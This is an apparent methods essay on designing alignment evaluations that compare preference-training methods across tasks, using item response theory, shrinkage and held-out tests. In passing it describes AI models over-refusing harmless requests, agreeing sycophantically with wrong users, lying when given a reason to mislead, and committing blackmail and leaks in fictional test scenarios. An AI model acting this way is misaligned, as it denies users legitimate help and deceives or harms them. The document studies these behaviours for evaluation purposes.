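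## Designing an alignment evaluation that measures task-dependent performance

One study can combine variance decomposition, item response theory and algorithm selection to estimate how well each feedback method suits each task. Researchers have carried out most of the steps separately, often for other purposes, but the complete procedure is still a proposal.

| Step | What researchers have done so far |
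|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | Hardy and colleagues did this for AI agents |
| 2. Train every method on several base models, with several seeds and equal tuning | Only parts of it. Spangher and colleagues tuned each method on one base model, and Karouzos and colleagues used two base models with one score per configuration |
| 3. Save the result for every test item | Some public collections do this |
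| 4. Fit one statistical model to all the results | Hardy and colleagues did this for AI agents |
| 5. Shrink noisy task effects | Land and Bikel did this for language models and reward models |
| 6. Test the recommendations on held-out tasks | Standard for logic solvers, a proposal for feedback methods |
| 7. Report a profile, intervals and the expected loss from using one method everywhere | A proposal |

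### The decision and the number of training runs

The team starts by writing down the choice it will make from the results. If it will release one assistant for all uses, it needs the method with the best average score, weighted by how often people will do each task. If it can train a separate model for each task, it needs to know which method suits each one. Before it sees any scores, it should also name the base models it might use and the smallest difference that would change its choice, say 2 points.

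Suppose a team compares five methods on three base models with three seeds each. If it uses its twelve tasks only for testing, it needs 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 training runs. If it trains on each task separately, it needs 540. A team that has already chosen one base model needs 15 runs in the first case and 180 in the second.

Tuning can take more compute than the main experiment. With eight trial settings for every method on every base model, the first design needs another 120 runs. The second design repeats the tuning for each training task, which adds 1,440 runs. Online methods usually take longer per run, so the team has to decide whether to give each method the same number of trials or the same compute time.

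Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model does its intended task, as practitioners do. They note that the developers of two well-known methods for safe fine-tuning used different settings, harmful questions and evaluators, which makes the results hard to compare. A team comparing feedback methods would choose every method's settings by the same validation score, using questions that do not appear in the final test.

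### Refusals, sycophancy and honesty

Refusal tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. Suppose a model trained with method A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, while a model trained with method B refuses 85% and 5%. A does better by 10 points on the harmful requests, and B does better by 25 points on the harmless ones. The ranking changes partly because A's model refuses more requests of both kinds. But B's model also distinguishes the two kinds better, with a gap of 4.7 in log-odds of refusal, compared with 3.8 for A's.

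A summary measure can reward caution even when a test includes harmless cases. R-Judge, for example, asks a language model whether the recorded actions of an AI agent are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of 21 language models scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records avoids this problem, because always answering "unsafe" then scores only 50%.

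A damaged model can also be scored as unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, some began answering harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The researchers also compared two definitions of safety, refusing a request and giving an answer without harmful content, and found that the two measures did not agree. The team designing the evaluation therefore needs to choose a definition of safety in advance and measure coherence separately.

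*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, by comparing how likely a model finds two fixed replies to each prompt. One reply endorses the user's harmful or biased premise and the other does not. The model counts as sycophantic on that prompt if it gives the endorsing reply a higher average log-probability per token. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, this method avoids the problem of incoherent answers and works even in languages that the model writes badly.

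However, that measure may be unfair for comparing feedback methods because SimPO, unlike DPO, directly trains the average log-probability per token. SimPO could change the measure more than DPO even if the two models' written answers were equally sycophantic. A team comparing them should also score some written answers.

Honesty tests have to separate lies from mistakes. One way is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to mislead, such as an instruction to promote a product. If a model answers correctly the first time and falsely the second, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Models trained with different methods know different things, so comparisons between them should use only questions that all of them answer correctly in the neutral version.

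### AI judges that favour one method

An AI judge biased towards one method's style or towards long answers can create an apparent interaction between method and task.

In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training small models, including two of their own. Bucket-SFT gives each type of conversation equal weight in SFT, and HDPO adds a penalty to DPO for answers that differ from what people write in similar situations. Two AI judges rated the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the overall scores for Chinese answers with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the base model.

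| Method | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.5 | 65.5 | −1.0 |
| SFT | 84.4 | 82.8 | −1.6 |
| DPO | 64.8 | 62.8 | −2.0 |
| Bucket-SFT | 85.1 | 83.0 | −2.1 |
| HDPO | 59.8 | 83.3 | +23.5 |

The Llama judge gave the first four slightly lower scores and kept them in the same order, but it ranked HDPO first instead of last. Human raters also put HDPO first for Chinese, at 4.79 out of 5 against 4.73 for Bucket-SFT. Those ratings pool four base models, with 25 prompts from each, so they cannot show which judge was right about this base model. On Gemma 2 2B, the two judges gave HDPO's Chinese answers 67.9 and 68.0, so a team that checked its judges only on Gemma would have missed the disagreement.

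*UDA* (2025) found that on Arena-Hard, some judges rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did and some rated them up to 38% lower, so no standard correction could fix both.

Adding a second judge takes fairly little compute because it requires no retraining. The team can have judges from at least two developers score every answer and add a method-by-judge term to the statistical model. People should also rate a random sample of answers for every combination of method and base model. No judge should be a model that supplied rewards or labels during training, since that training may have favored answers that this particular model scores highly.

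### Safety scores that track general capability

Some safety scores rise as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues measured this across 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored each model on a set of capability tests and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component captured about 71% of the variation in scores. They then correlated the models' ranks on it with their ranks on tests used to measure alignment or safety.

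The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A higher MT-Bench score is therefore weak evidence that a model's alignment has improved separately from its capability.

Later studies found a less uniform pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between general capability and unsafe behaviour in agent tasks, with some of the most capable models among the worst. Wang and colleagues found that a combined score for knowledge and reasoning correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Even within R-Judge, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with the average accuracy on safe and unsafe records but at 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. A team therefore can't assume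 that one correction for capability will suit every safety test.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how such a correlation can come entirely from overall differences. Across 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the model. After subtracting each model's mean and each language's mean, which gives the same kind of leftover as in a two-way table of methods and tasks, the correlation was −0.03. A model that did unusually well on MMLU in one language was no safer in that language than its overall results would predict.

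Comparing feedback methods on the same base model has a similar benefit, because training starts from the same capability under every method. Training can still change that capability, so the team should run capability tests alongside the safety tests. It should subtract capability from a safety score only if it wants to claim that a method improves safety other than by raising capability. Greater safety is useful to a team choosing which model to release, even if it comes from greater capability.

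### A record for every item

The later steps need the result for each item, so averages are not enough. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared format for these results. Each record describes one evaluation run, including who ran it, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional companion file holds the prompt, output, reference answer and score for every item. Converters translate results from three widely used evaluation programs into this format.

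In May 2026, the accompanying database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many records lacked important settings. Averaged over 31 reporting formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Such omissions matter because LLaMA 65B has scored 63.7 on MMLU with one piece of evaluation software and 48.8 with another.

The format only partly supports human preference judgements, which many alignment studies need. It identifies models mainly by developer and name, so a team comparing feedback methods would have to add the base model, method, training data, seed, judge and number of settings tried, perhaps in the field for additional details. If the team keeps the full outputs, it can rescore them later with another judge or a different rule about answer format.

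Some items produce the same result for every model. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items, many of them from safety tests, before fitting their statistical model, because they cannot help rank models. A team should still keep these items in its records, since they count towards the failure rate that users experience.

### A joint model of methods, tasks and base models

The statistical model combines item response theory with the variance components. Let P be the probability that the model made by applying method m to base model k passes item i, which belongs to task t. Then

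$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta(k) + \alpha(m) + \eta(m,t) + \kappa(m,k) - b(i)$$

Here θ(k) is the base model's ability, α(m) is the method's overall effect and b(i) is the item's difficulty. The method-by-task interaction is η(m,t), now in log-odds, and the method-by-base-model interaction is κ(m,k). Each kind of interaction is set to average zero, to separate it from the overall effects.

Suppose a base model has ability 0.5 and an item has difficulty 0.4. An average method, whose three method terms are all zero, has log-odds of 0.1 and a success rate of 52%. A method with an overall effect of 0.3, a task interaction of 0.4 and a base-model interaction of −0.2 has log-odds of 0.6 and a success rate of 65%. The base model's ability and the item's difficulty cancel when we compare the two methods' log-odds on this item. Unlike item response models with one ability, this model allows crossovers,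 because the task interaction η can be higher for one method on code and for another on chat.

The formula also needs a term for each training run. Without it, the analysis would treat a thousand items from one lucky run as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the method.

Some combinations can be missing as long as the remaining ones overlap, as in the analysis of AI agents by Hardy and colleagues. If a team used GRPO only on Llama and DPO only on OLMo, no analysis could separate the effect of the method from that of the base model.

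### Shrinking noisy task effects

The largest task effects in a study are usually too large, because chance helped to put them at the top. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling each estimate towards zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects and e the standard deviation of the error. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate is

$$\text{observed effect} \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

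Suppose KTO does 4 points better against DPO on code than their overall results predict, and s and e are both 3 points. The shrunken estimate of this difference is 4 × 9/(9 + 9) = 2 points. If DPO leads by 3 points overall, KTO leads by 1 point on code in the raw results, but DPO leads by 1 point after shrinkage. There is still an 83% chance that KTO does better against DPO on code than it does overall, though probably not by enough to make it the better choice for code.

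More training runs reduce the shrinkage. If all the error came from training runs, tripling the number of runs would lower e to about 1.7 and raise the estimate to 3 points, and the two methods would tie. Land and Bikel shrank their estimates of each model's ability on each section of their benchmarks towards the model's overall ability.

Shrinkage can mislead when a team has good reason to expect an unusual effect. If the team expects online training to suit code because software tests can check the answers, it could shrink that effect towards the average for tasks with checkable answers instead of towards zero. A Bayesian analysis can also allow for uncertainty about s.

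### Tests on held-out tasks

The team next checks whether choosing a method for each task beats always using the overall winner. It sets aside one task, fits the joint model to the other eleven, chooses a method for the missing task and looks up how well that method did. It then repeats this for every task. The team has to leave out closely related tasks together, such as two kinds of summarisation, or the test will be too easy.

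The joint model alone cannot pass this test. It has no data on the new task, so it predicts zero for every method-by-task effect and ranks the overall winner for that base model first. To do better, the team has to add information about the task, such as how often the base model already succeeds or whether a program can check the answers. Short trial runs on the new task could also help.

Twelve tasks may be too few to show whether selecting a method for each task helps. Suppose the selector chooses the overall winner on eight tasks, gains 3 points on three others and loses 2 on the last. Its average gain is about 0.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6, so the team would have no firm evidence of a benefit.

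Hardy and colleagues ran a related test for overall rankings, comparing their estimates of language models' general strength with results on four agent benchmarks left out of the analysis. By their measure of agreement, the estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks did, compared with 73% for a plain average of scores. Three of the four benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with their data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

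Patterns in small sets of models often disappear when more models are tested. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

### A profile instead of one score

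The final report would give each method's estimated result on every task, with intervals, and the generalizability coefficient of the overall ranking. It would also give the expected loss from using A, the overall winner in this invented example, on every task.

| Task | Share of use | Method with the best estimate | Lead over A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | A | – | – |
| Code | 25% | B | 2 points | −2 to 6 |
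| Medical answers | 15% | C | 4 points | 1 to 7 |

The expected loss is 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.1 points. More than half of it comes from medical answers, the only task where the interval excludes zero. The team might reasonably train one extra model for medical questions and use A for everything else. The leads should be shrunken estimates, because raw ones would exaggerate the loss, just as noise inflates the virtual best. Any safety task with a minimum score is excluded from this average.

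### What published data can support

Most recent alignment data cover finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else besides the feedback method. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, one of the largest collections of item-level results. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) combined three sets of prompts to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests. A team could use such data to estimate item difficulties or choose tests, but not to estimate how methods interact with tasks.

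| Data | Coverage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEval | More than 10.7 million responses from 444 models | Does not isolate the feedback method |
| *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* | 47,496 responses to refusal tests | Only four models |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 22 models on four agent-safety tests | Finished models from nine developers |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Ten models in ten languages | Few models, all finished products |
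| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | About 240 training runs, with raw outputs | One model family, no safety tests and no separate tuning |

The last dataset comes closest because anyone could fit a version of the joint model to its raw outputs. The fitted model would describe methods trained on school-level mathematics and tested on mathematics and general reasoning.

Evaluators can also avoid new training runs at the start by using public checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested the SFT, DPO and final versions of the open model Tülu 3 and sorted their responses into categories of behaviour. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the most common category covered 96.1% of responses to subjective questions after SFT and 95.8% after DPO. On safety questions, its share fell from 95.3% to 56.7%. The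 effect of the DPO stage therefore depended heavily on the type of question. However, these checkpoints cannot show whether a rival method would have done better, because they come from successive stages of a single pipeline.

### When the study costs more than it returns

If the methods barely differ, a team may gain more by spending its money on data or a larger model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points on GSM8K, the broad type of training about 10, online rather than offline training about 9, and the choice of loss function about 1. The 1-point estimate does not fit SimPO, which did far worse than DPO at 1.5B parameters, but it may be about right for methods more similar to DPO.

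The possible return depends on the size of the interaction. Suppose five methods are equally good on average, and s and e are the standard deviations of their task effects and of the error. The method that looks best on a task will beat a method chosen in advance by an average of

$$\frac{1.16\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With an error of 3 points, the expected gains are as follows.

| Interaction (s) | Expected gain per task |
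|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 3 points | 2.5 points |

The objection is therefore strong when the candidates are well-tuned variants of one method and their task effects are below about 1 point. It also holds when the tests are far from the training data. For the 7B models in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the methods' scores spanned 9.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.7 on general reasoning. A team with one task doesn't need the full design either, since it can compare a few methods on that task.

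The objection is weaker when the candidates include both online and offline methods, or when small differences have serious consequences. If one method raises the rate of harmful answers by half a percentage point, it adds 5,000 harmful answers per million risky requests.

A pilot can show which situation the team is in. Testing five methods on three very different training tasks, with three seeds and one base model, takes 45 runs, plus tuning. Runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* cost about $3 each on average, so 45 runs with small models would cost about $130, compared with about $1,600 for the 540-run design. If the estimated interaction in the pilot is 0.5 points, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 1 point, or somewhat more after allowing for noise. The team could then stop and use the overall winner, especially if it chose the three tasks because they seemed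 likely to favour different methods.
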